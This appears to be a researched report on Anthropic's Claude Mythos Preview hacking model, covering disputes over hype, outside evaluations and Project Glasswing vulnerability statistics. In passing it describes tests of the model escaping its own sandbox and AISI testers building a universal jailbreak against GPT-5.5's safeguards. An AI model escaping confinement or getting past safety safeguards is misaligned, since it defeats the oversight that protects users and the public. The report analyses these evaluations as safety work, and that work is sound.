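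By 10 April, Fortune (2026) had reported that some analysts considered such limited releases marketing, although most agreed that AI hacking had reached a dangerous point. Five days later, a Mashable headline asked whether the release was a "PR stunt". The computer scientist Cal Newport then made the fullest early case against the coverage in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*. He pointed out that Anthropic had said nearly the same thing in February, when it credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 zero-days, some of them decades old. He also noted that Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark, up from 66.6% for Opus 4.6, and called this solid but incremental progress.

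Newport was right that finding zero-days was not a new ability, and many alarmed readers had not known this. Nolan had covered the earlier claim in *Anthropic’s newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* (2026), about a model that Anthropic sold to the public. But the company's main new claim was about exploits, where its own figures rose from 2 to 181. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues confirmed in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the ability to build complete attacks had worried them most. The benchmark scores are also less reassuring than Newport suggested, because a rise from 66.6% to 83.1% means the model failed about half as often.

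His essay wrongly credits IBM with the 2024 GPT-4 study by the Illinois team, and a reader complained that it presents one experiment with small models as two separate findings. Newport concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until somebody verifies them. That is sensible advice for claims with no outside support, but it applies equally to his own suggestion that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks.

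The security expert Bruce Schneier took two rather different tones. In a mid-April interview titled *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* (Schneier), he argued that smaller models were just as capable and that the evidence for a great leap was weak. In his essay with Lie, posted on his blog on 17 April, he called Anthropic's decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness" but objected to the missing data. He and Lie wrote that the public had seen a "highlight reel" and had no idea how often Mythos raised false alarms.

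Schneier and Lie wanted to know how often the model's unfiltered reports were false alarms. Carlini and colleagues had partly addressed this. They concentrated on a kind of flaw for which a standard tool automatically confirms a crash, and they reported no false alarms in FFmpeg, but they gave no overall rate for the unfiltered reports.

While experts argued about the claim, some journalists treated the restriction as proof of it. On 29 April, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) offered "Six facts. No hyperbole." One was that a new model was so powerful that its maker would not release it to the public. Anthropic did withhold the model, but the reason came from Anthropic's own account, and Axios presented both as equally certain.

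Nobody seems to have published a count of articles or searches about Mythos itself, or a poll that tracked concern about it, so it is unclear when attention peaked or how fast it fell. The closest figures come from Medianet, an Australian media-monitoring company, and cover Claude as a whole. Australian news sites published roughly 700 online articles a month mentioning Claude for most of 2025, and 2,236 in February 2026. In March and April, Claude's coverage stayed above 80% of ChatGPT's. The February jump came before the Mythos leak, so something else must have started it, and Claude's monthly totals don't isolate the effect of the leak or the announcement.

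The argument about motives lasted into the summer. In a June *New York Times* essay, Newport criticised a new Anthropic report about AI systems designing their successors, calling it "a classic of the form". The blog post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) recommended the essay and repeated his joke that the company should win a Nobel Prize in marketing.

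### The charge of marketing

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" in a podcast on 21 April, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb and then offering to sell a bomb shelter for $100 million, but only to customers you choose. He conceded that some of the safety concerns were real.

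Altman had an obvious interest in saying this, but the charge doesn't rest on his word alone. Anthropic sells AI models to large companies, and every large company will want to run a model that can break into almost anything on its own software before somebody else does. Other firms could see from the list of launch partners that Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase already had it. The credits let partners build the model into their work before they had to pay for it. According to the leaked files, the company was also planning to let chief executives try unreleased models at a country retreat held as part of its sales drive.

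The timing also suited investors. The day before the announcement, news came out that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion, as the podcaster Rob Wiblin remarked in a passage that *Against credulous AI hype* quotes. The Mythos announcement cannot have caused that growth, but it gave investors a reason to expect more. A famous columnist also assured readers that the danger was real, which gave the company a kind of publicity it could not have bought through advertising.

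Above all, Anthropic controlled the evidence. It picked the examples, hired the contractors who checked them and decided who could use the model. Coordinated disclosure gave it a respectable reason to withhold almost everything else. These conditions would have made it easy to exaggerate the model's abilities, and critics who suspected exaggeration could not test the model to prove it.

### The replies

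One answer is that the restriction cost Anthropic money. Bau (2026), an AI researcher who describes himself as a believer in Anthropic's approach, wrote that OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 had felt like theatre because it had nothing at stake. He found the case for restraint much clearer with Mythos. Anthropic had its most powerful model ready and a fast-growing business to sell it through, so every month without a general release meant lost sales.

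It is hard to say how much money Anthropic lost. If Mythos was as expensive to run as the leaked draft suggested, the company might not have been able to serve millions of customers anyway. It could also recover some of the money later by selling a cheaper successor. The announcement did not include figures for Anthropic's computing capacity and costs in April 2026, which would show whether the company gave up a lot of money or only presented a shortage of computing capacity as a principled choice.

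The partners' involvement is a better reason to doubt that Anthropic invented the danger. Google makes competing models, and Microsoft and Amazon have their own AI businesses. Several partners had been using Mythos for weeks by 7 April and would have noticed if it was useless. But the partners also had a financial interest in Mythos. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered it to participants through their cloud services, and the shares of the security firms among the partners rose. So Anthropic probably didn't invent the danger, but it could have exaggerated it.

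Anthropic had also issued warnings before it had this product to promote. It reported the GTG-1002 campaign in November, even though the attackers had used its own tool. In February it acknowledged that the abilities of Opus 4.6 could help attackers but released the model anyway, so it did not withhold every model it described as risky. A month before the Mythos announcement, its testers wrote that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A company merely trying to frighten people would have had little reason to publish that limitation.

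The leaked draft is weaker evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than the company's private warnings to senior officials, which Nolan mentioned on launch day, citing Axios. The draft was private when Fortune found it, but Anthropic had written it for customers and the press. The warnings brought no publicity until somebody leaked them, though a company may also have commercial reasons to impress a government.

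Altman's own record makes his criticism awkward. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, he wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and in 2023 he signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. By the time he made the bomb shelter remark, OpenAI had announced that it would keep GPT-5.4-Cyber from the general public, according to Schneier and Lie. OpenAI may have done so because it saw a similar danger in its model, or because it had noticed that a restricted release was good publicity.

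### How a true warning can also sell

Suppose Mythos can find the missing check in Ledgerline, the invented billing program, and write an exploit for it. If Anthropic announces this, hospitals have good reason to worry, and Ledgerline's maker has good reason to buy access and fix the flaw first. The announcement would be both a warning and an advertisement, even though it is true. Anthropic made a similar point about the technology, writing that the same improvements help Mythos both patch flaws and exploit them.

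People who argued about "hype" often conflated whether Mythos could do what Anthropic claimed with why Anthropic restricted it. Marcus and Newport mostly disputed the ability, while Altman attacked the motive. Anthropic could have described the model accurately and still restricted it for profit, or it could have overestimated the results and been sincerely frightened by them.

Outsiders can settle the first question without knowing anyone's motives. They would need to run the same model on complete programs without hints, count its false alarms, and compare it with older models under the same conditions. Software makers can confirm which reported flaws were real, and once Anthropic releases the documents, anyone can check them against the published hashes. Some of this evidence arrived quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found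 "a step up" over earlier models in a field that was already improving fast, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reported an unprecedented number of security fixes made with help from Mythos and other models.

The motive for the restriction is harder to establish. Dated internal records could show whether Anthropic's safety testers or its sales staff proposed it, and whether the company had enough computing power for a general release. It would also help to know how Anthropic chose the organisations that got access. Giving access to maintainers of essential software who had no money before rich customers would support the safety explanation.

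Anthropic's later behaviour is only partial evidence of why it restricted the model. On 6 October 2026 it expanded a programme that gives qualifying security professionals its most capable models with fewer blocks on hacking tasks. This is consistent with its promise in April to widen access as safeguards improved, but a company that had restricted its model because it was short of computing power would also have widened access once it had enough.

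## How outside researchers and government testers checked the Mythos claims

Few outsiders could run Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so most of the early checks were done without it. Critics examined Anthropic's descriptions of its own tests, and a security start-up tried Anthropic's published examples on cheaper models. AISI, the UK government's testing body, had access to Mythos and ran its own exercises. Later benchmarks distinguished finding a flaw from building a working exploit for it, which much of the coverage had treated as one ability.

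### The missing sandbox

Philo Groves, one of the critics Newport cited, correctly objected that Mythos's attack on Firefox needed common security features to be switched off and relied on flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found. Marcus concluded that the result was a proof of concept, not an immediate threat.

How much the missing sandbox matters depends on how the test worked, which Anthropic explained in the Mythos system card, a document about testing and risk that developers publish alongside a new model. The testers sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found into 50 groups and gave Mythos five attempts at each, 250 in all. To succeed, Mythos had to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which a web page's code should never be able to do. It succeeded in 181 attempts, or 72.4%.

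Some people repeated the percentage without its conditions. *Against credulous AI hype* objects to a passage in which Rob Wiblin wrote that Mythos could turn a Firefox bug into a way to do "something really bad" 72% of the time. The objection is fair because the passage doesn't mention that the sandbox was missing. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* also mocks the small number of runs, since a fuzzer, a program that feeds software random input until it crashes, tries that many inputs in a millisecond. But the test measured whether Mythos could turn crashes it already had into attacks.

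Opus 4.6 was also tested without the sandbox, so the missing sandbox can't explain why Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos 181 times.

Anthropic disclosed a bigger limitation in the system card. Almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the model started from. When the testers removed those two flaws and reran the test, Mythos still beat the older models. In total, it could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and not reliably. The 181 successes are therefore good evidence that Mythos could pick a promising flaw and exploit it, but not that it could exploit many different flaws in Firefox.

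Outside testers with an early version of Mythos checked whether it could escape another kind of sandbox, the kind that confines the model itself. It was good at escaping through known flaws and configuration mistakes, but in a harder test it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox. So in April, no outside evidence supported Anthropic's report of a browser attack that got through two sandboxes.

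### Small models and supplied code

Within two days of the announcement, Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of the security start-up AISLE, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis as Mythos. AISLE runs its own system for finding and fixing flaws, which can use different companies' models, so it benefits if customers decide that the system matters more than the model.

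Fort extracted the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and asked models to assess it for security problems. Each model answered in a single reply, without tools. For a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, he also explained where the code's input came from. All eight models spotted that flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, while Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens for Mythos.

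The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model, worked out the full chain of errors and suggested essentially the right repair, and another model partly succeeded. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, but it labeled the OpenBSD code secure. Fort calls this a "jagged" frontier, because a model that does well on one security task may fail at another.

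Fort published the transcripts, and there is no reason to doubt the results, but the models had an easier job than Mythos did. Suppose the code of Ledgerline, the invented billing program, consists of 10,000 short functions, and one of them doesn't check who is requesting a bill. Fort's test amounts to giving a model that function and asking what is wrong with it. In a real search, the model must first work out which function deserves attention. Fort sometimes also hinted at the kind of error, as readers noted in a forum discussion of *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*.

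False alarms further weaken the comparison, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable will pass any test that contains only vulnerable code. Chase Brower, a reader, gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times on each version of the code, old and repaired, and added the results to his article on 9 April. All six found the flaw in the old code every time. On the repaired code they raised 12 false alarms in 18 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

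When a model checks a whole program, even a modest rate of false alarms can produce far more wrong reports than real finds. Suppose ten of Ledgerline's 10,000 functions contain a flaw, and a model catches all ten but also wrongly flags one in ten of the sound functions. Its users receive 1,009 reports that all need checking, and 999 of them are wrong.

Fort answers that the system around the model should narrow the search and weed out false alarms. Cheap models can then scan everything, whereas an expensive one has to guess where to look. Anthropic used such a system too. Carlini and colleagues write that Claude first ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws. Separate copies of Mythos then each focused on a different file, and a final copy filtered out trivial reports. But each searching copy started with a whole file and only a general request to find a vulnerability,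 and it could run the program to check for suspected flaws.

Two other efforts covered more of the process. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* describes how Niels Provos replicated findings from models like Mythos by running Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a harness, which is software that gives a model tools and memory and organises its work. His result supports Fort's point about systems, but it doesn't show that small models are enough, because both are strong commercial models. Later, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counted three CVEs each for AISLE and Anthropic in FreeBSD during the same release cycle. That was a search of real software without supplied answers, though three is a small number and AISLE made the comparison itself.

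Small models did less well at building exploits. Fort described a practical obstacle that Mythos had overcome in its FreeBSD attack and asked the models how to get past it. None found the same solution, but several proposed others, which he did not test. He accepts that this kind of inventive step sets models like Mythos apart, although he expects the gap to narrow once smaller models get tools.

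### AISI's tests on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small target and retrieve hidden data. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. UC Today judged this broadly in line with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's other recent models, but saw a clearer difference in AISI's longer test.

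That test used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network with around 20 machines. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, and it did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary computers that come before the industrial equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with that equipment.

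Neither range had active defenders or the defensive software that many companies use, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. A hospital with a good security team, for example, might notice the intruder at step five and disconnect the machine. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

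Reporters mentioned this limit but differed in what they emphasised. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* included the condition in its headline and led with what the model could do. Tom Quinn, writing for the Scottish site Digit, emphasised what AISI could not determine and reported that the question remained open.

AISI's later figures for the same exercises look inconsistent until one separates them by date and by version of the model:

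| Results published | Model | Expert exercises | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | Mythos, earlier version | 73% | 3 of 10 | unsolved |
| 30 April | Mythos, earlier version | 68.6% | 3 of 10 | unsolved |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 | unsolved |
| 13 May | Mythos, newer version | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 13 May | GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 | unsolved |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports expert scores from 30 April of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos, without explaining why the Mythos figure had dropped from 73%. The change may be very small. Both scores, along with the article's 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, fit a set of 21 exercises with five attempts at each. If AISI counted this way, Mythos dropped by about five attempts out of 105, which a fresh set of runs or a change to one exercise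 could produce. GPT-5.5 would have beaten Mythos by three attempts, and the article notes that the gap was within the margin of error. The fair comparison is still between the two 30 April scores, since they appeared side by side.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the range results changed because the institute had received a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the same model. The research group Epoch AI identifies this as the version Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. So the widely reported tie with GPT-5.5 involved a weaker version of Mythos than the one Apple and Microsoft were using.

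With only ten attempts, 3 against 2 is weak evidence of a difference, and even 6 against 3 could be luck. The Cooling Tower result strengthens the case somewhat, because the newer Mythos finished it three times and no other model had finished it.

### ExploitBench and XBOW

Some of the tests available in April were too easy to separate the best models. The scores of 83.1% and 66.6% that Newport called incremental progress came from CyberGym, where a model must reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that the best models may already be close to the highest score the benchmark allows. It also uses an updated score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which narrows the gap. A small gap near the maximum score is weak evidence for or against a large improvement in ability.

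ExploitBench is a harder test, containing 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. A model gets a description of each flaw and has to build an exploit with the standard protections switched on, but does not have to escape the browser's sandbox. This partly addresses the complaint about Firefox, since fewer of the normal defences are missing. The model earns credit for up to 16 capabilities as it gains more control, and full marks if it can run code of its choice. ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs, switches the standard protections off.

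Epoch AI lists both among the benchmarks on which Mythos made its biggest gains. Epoch could download the full ExploitBench runs for the other models, but for the April version of Mythos it had to use average scores from the benchmark's website. Epoch's compilation of public evidence draws heavily on AISI's tests and includes no results from CAISI, the American government's testing body.

Anthropic gave the security company XBOW access to Mythos. XBOW ran its own test of attacks on web applications and published results for six leading models. Epoch AI included those results but could not confirm further details with XBOW. According to gentic.news, XBOW also found that Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. Even if the figure is right, its importance depends on how many flaws Opus 4.6 missed. If Opus 4.6 missed half of them, Mythos would still miss 29%, but if it missed 5%, Mythos would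 miss about 3%. XBOW had no need to flatter Anthropic's model, but it could not repeat the test without Anthropic's permission.

### On trend or ahead of it

In May, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was "not actually far off trend". He relied on the writer Ramez Naam's graph of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. Others cited Anthropic's own version of the index, on which Mythos seemed to represent about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A commenter on Benjamin Todd's Substack pointed out that both readings used the same data points from Anthropic.

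In the system card, Anthropic calculated that its models' progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it split the trend line. It warned that the error bars for Mythos were large because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it well.

AISI measured only hacking ability, using the length of the longest hacking tasks a model could complete with 80% reliability, based on the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. Marcus and AISI could therefore both be right, because general ability can rise steadily while hacking ability rises much faster.

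Marcus also complained that a popular graph of AI progress in software work, by the research group METR, counts a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time. That criticism applies less to AISI's results, which use a higher threshold, especially since Mythos completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. But because Mythos got perfect scores on those tasks, and the longest would take an expert only 12 hours, AISI could tell that Mythos was above the trend but not how far above. With only six tasks of eight hours or more, it also could not tell whether the two models marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

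Firmer evidence came in June, when Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building. It found the April version of Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. The size of Mythos's lead is uncertain, but Marcus's description of the model as "incrementally better" was too dismissive of its hacking ability.

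### The reassessment in May

Some of the press had become more sceptical before Epoch AI published. On 5 May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. An Ars Technica article, quoted in Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests*, referred to the "supposedly outsize" threat from Mythos. On 13 May, Schneier's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) said that a smaller, cheaper model was "also just as good" if the user gave it more help. Fort had claimed less, writing that his experiments did not demonstrate that open models could find the FreeBSD flaw and build an attack on their own.

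AISI published the stronger results for Mythos on the same day as Schneier's post. Those results and Epoch AI's analysis both weakened the claim that GPT-5.5 had fully caught up. But the sceptics' case held up better on finding flaws. Epoch AI judged that earlier models were already very good at this, and that partners might have found so many flaws with Mythos because they were suddenly spending much more on the search. It thought Mythos had probably improved more at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

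The absence of a catastrophe after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public is weak evidence of safety, although it reassured some sceptics. Attackers need time to adopt a new tool, and victims may not notice a break-in for months. OpenAI had also trained or programmed the public model to refuse harmful requests, so its release did not show what would happen without those safeguards. AISI's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method that got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated its protections, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

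By the end of June, the argument that Mythos was less special had become a warning about ordinary models. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), the security executive Phil Venables described companies that panicked because they couldn't get Mythos, then ran an ordinary model on their own code and "freaked out anyway" at the number of flaws it found.

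### What held up, and who heard about it

The claim about exploits had the best support. Results from AISI's ranges and the newer benchmarks both supported a large improvement, and the strongest results came after the initial doubts. The evidence on attacking companies was narrower, because nobody had yet shown that Mythos could take over a well-defended network.

Anthropic's broadest claims, about every major operating system and browser and about thousands of severe unpublished flaws, remained largely untested. No public benchmark could measure how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in source code. Anthropic had a private one, in which models try to crash roughly a thousand open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, compared with about 250 to 275 for each of two earlier models. In the most serious category, full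 control of the program, Mythos succeeded on ten targets and the earlier models on none. These results fit Epoch AI's view that the model improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them, but they come from Anthropic's own testing.

Nobody seems to have counted how much coverage the checks received. Technology and business outlets reported them quickly, as did some general news sites. Shah (2026) covered the May results for the Pakistani broadcaster ARY News in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The checks also led to dramatic headlines. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that Mythos had cleared "all cyberattack simulations" from Britain's AI safety agency. Mythos had failed 4 of 10 attempts at one of the two simulations and 7 of 10 at the other.

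## What Project Glasswing did for finding and fixing flaws

The organisations in Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own programs and open-source software for flaws, and they found flaws much faster than anyone could check, report and repair them. We can judge what the programme did for security only by tracking what happened to the findings.

### Credits, cash and new members

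Anthropic's support consisted mostly of up to $100 million in free credits for running its model, Mythos. The credits did not pay for the engineers who had to check and fix the flaws it found. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash, with $2.5 million going to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, two security projects within the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

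On 2 June 2026 Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, which had been scarce in the first group. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, Bloomberg reported, so outsiders can't check how it chose them.

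Anthropic also wrote in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In August it set aside $35 million for groups that help open-source projects with their security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). This money, too, came as credits for using Claude. In October the company moved Glasswing's members into its wider access programme for security professionals.

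### From a model's report to a repaired machine

The partners keep most of their findings private. But Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, and Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for that work.

Suppose that Ledgerline, the invented billing program, is open-source, and that Claude notices its missing check. The finding joins a list of candidates. One of six outside security firms working for Anthropic tries to reproduce the problem and judges how serious it is. If the flaw is real, the firm writes a report for Ledgerline's maintainers, who look after the code and may be volunteers. If they agree, they write, test and release a patch, which each hospital then has to install.

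Anthropic can also skip the outside firm and send the finding straight to the maintainers, who then have to check for themselves whether it is real.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | no total for all severities | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | not measured | not measured |

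Coopersmith (2026) gives the May totals for reports and patches in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list. The November figures include flaws found by Claude models other than Mythos.

The first backlog forms before maintainers hear about a flaw. By November, outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, about one in six, and confirmed 94% of those, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws to maintainers. Maintainers already knew about some of the others, and Anthropic admits that it has yet to report many real flaws because it lacks the capacity. The other 3,225 reports went directly to maintainers without outside review.

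Maintainers have a longer backlog. Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers released 532 patches in those 164 days. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped sending reports. The true backlog may be smaller, because some reports are false alarms and some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

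In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. An average like this can only include patched flaws, so it leaves out the ones that are taking longest.

A patch for an open-source component also takes more steps to reach users than a patch for a finished program. Mythos found a way to forge security certificates that wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, would accept. The maintainers fixed the flaw, but a manufacturer that built wolfSSL into its product must then release its own update, and the product's owner has to install it. Anthropic counts the flaw as patched once the maintainers have fixed it.

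### How serious the flaws were

The model's severity ratings looked less accurate in the larger sample that Anthropic published in May than in the 198 checked reports behind its April estimate. Reviewers checked 1,752 reported open-source flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical, the two top grades. They found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094, or 62% of those checked, deserved either grade.

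Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 flaws that Mythos had rated as serious and projected that nearly 3,900 of them were. This supports the company's claim to have found thousands of severe flaws, although Mythos's count was over 50% higher than the projection.

About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's detailed ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so he knows these records well but also has a product to promote. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers know how people use their software, but they may also prefer not to call their own mistakes critical.

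Garrity counted 202 fixed findings in the ledger and 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn, which made him doubt the company's high confirmation rate. He doesn't establish why Anthropic withdrew them, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rate is wrong. The rate is still less meaningful than it seems, because Anthropic includes real flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

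Anthropic's records did not match each other either, with its summary giving 421 patched flaws when its ledger showed 202. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Such wasted work becomes more likely the longer a flaw waits in the queue.

### What the partners reported

The programme's two best-known results come from Anthropic's May update. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month.

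The Firefox figure counts repairs in a released product. Firefox normally updates itself, so the fixes probably reached many users quickly. The 10,000 figure counts only flaws found. Anthropic did not say who had confirmed them, how many came from each partner or how many had a patch. It argued that details would put users at risk until patches were widely installed. That is a fair reason to withhold descriptions of the flaws, but a poor reason to withhold totals.

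It isn't clear who found the flaws. At the top of the update, Anthropic wrote that "we and our approximately 50 partners" had found more than 10,000, but further down it credited them to the partners alone. If the first wording is right, the total may include some of the 6,202 flaws that Mythos had rated as serious in Anthropic's own search of open-source code.

Cloudflare, which runs internet services for other companies, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

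Anthropic wrote that "patched software is being rolled out much more quickly", but its evidence was mostly about producing patches. Palo Alto Networks had released over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its monthly batches to keep growing. A hospital's technicians would see these figures as extra work, because they have more patches to test and install and received no credits or staff for it.

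Companies could fix flaws faster in code they controlled. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws with the publicly available Opus 4.7. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic says this is mainly because a company assigns its own engineers, while an open-source project usually depends on volunteers and has to coordinate with whoever found the flaw.

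### Mosk's study of the CVE catalogue

Anthropic and its partners supplied all of these figures, and none of them shows what would have happened without Mythos. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a working paper by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London, addresses both problems. He used public records of 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. All had CVE numbers except 720, which came from China's national database. He assigned each flaw to the company whose product contained it, regardless of who found it.

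His treated group, the companies with access, is the 12 launch partners (counting Anthropic) and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic's terms had barred Chinese-controlled companies from its models since September 2025, so none of them could join later. Mosk also used 26 large firms from other countries, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe, but only up to May, because some may have gained access in the June expansion. In another check, he added nine Russian firms to the Chinese group, but the results barely changed because the Russian firms had published only ten flaws.

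The study uses a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a partner's monthly total rises from 20 published flaws to 60, while a Chinese firm's rises from 10 to 15. The partner's total tripled, but the Chinese firm's grew by half without Mythos, perhaps because everyone's tools were improving. Dividing 3 by 1.5 gives the estimated effect of Mythos, a doubling. Mosk did the equivalent for all 280 firms, comparing the six months before the launch with the six months after it.

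This reasoning works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the programme. Nobody can observe that, but Mosk looked for evidence against it. The groups did not clearly diverge in the months before partners got the model in March. When he treated the launch as if it had happened a year earlier, he found no effect.

Relative to the Chinese firms, the partners' disclosures rose by about 120%, or about 36 more flaws a month for a firm that used to publish 29. Disclosure here means publication, whereas Anthropic counts a flaw as disclosed once it has told the maintainers. The estimate is imprecise because there are only 13 treated firms, with a plausible range of roughly 40% to 240%. It does not depend on any single company, though. Without Google, which had one of the largest increases, the estimate is still a doubling.

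High-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level relative to the Chinese firms, so the additional flaws were not trivial. Partners also found more than the memory errors that a crash confirms automatically. Flaws that a tester can recognise only by understanding what the program is supposed to do, like Ledgerline's missing check, roughly doubled.

Mosk found little sign that the partners had published a backlog of old flaws to coincide with the launch. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months didn't change. Discoveries credited to the average partner's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32.

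Repairs did not slow down among the flaws that Mosk could follow. The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers, reports them to software makers and records how long each repair takes. In its records, partners took no longer than before to fix flaws, relative to other companies. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, still passed on fixes for partners' flaws in a median of one day.

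These records omit flaws that haven't been published yet, so they wouldn't show a backlog. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 firms. Anthropic said its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. The comparison is loose because the groups differ, but it suggests that the partners had far more unpublished flaws than published ones.

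### Where the outside researchers went

Independent researchers who search big companies' code for bug bounties had no access to Mythos. Mosk followed 7,237 outside people and teams who had received credit for a flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the launch than researchers without that background. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other companies outside China and were no more likely to stop working.

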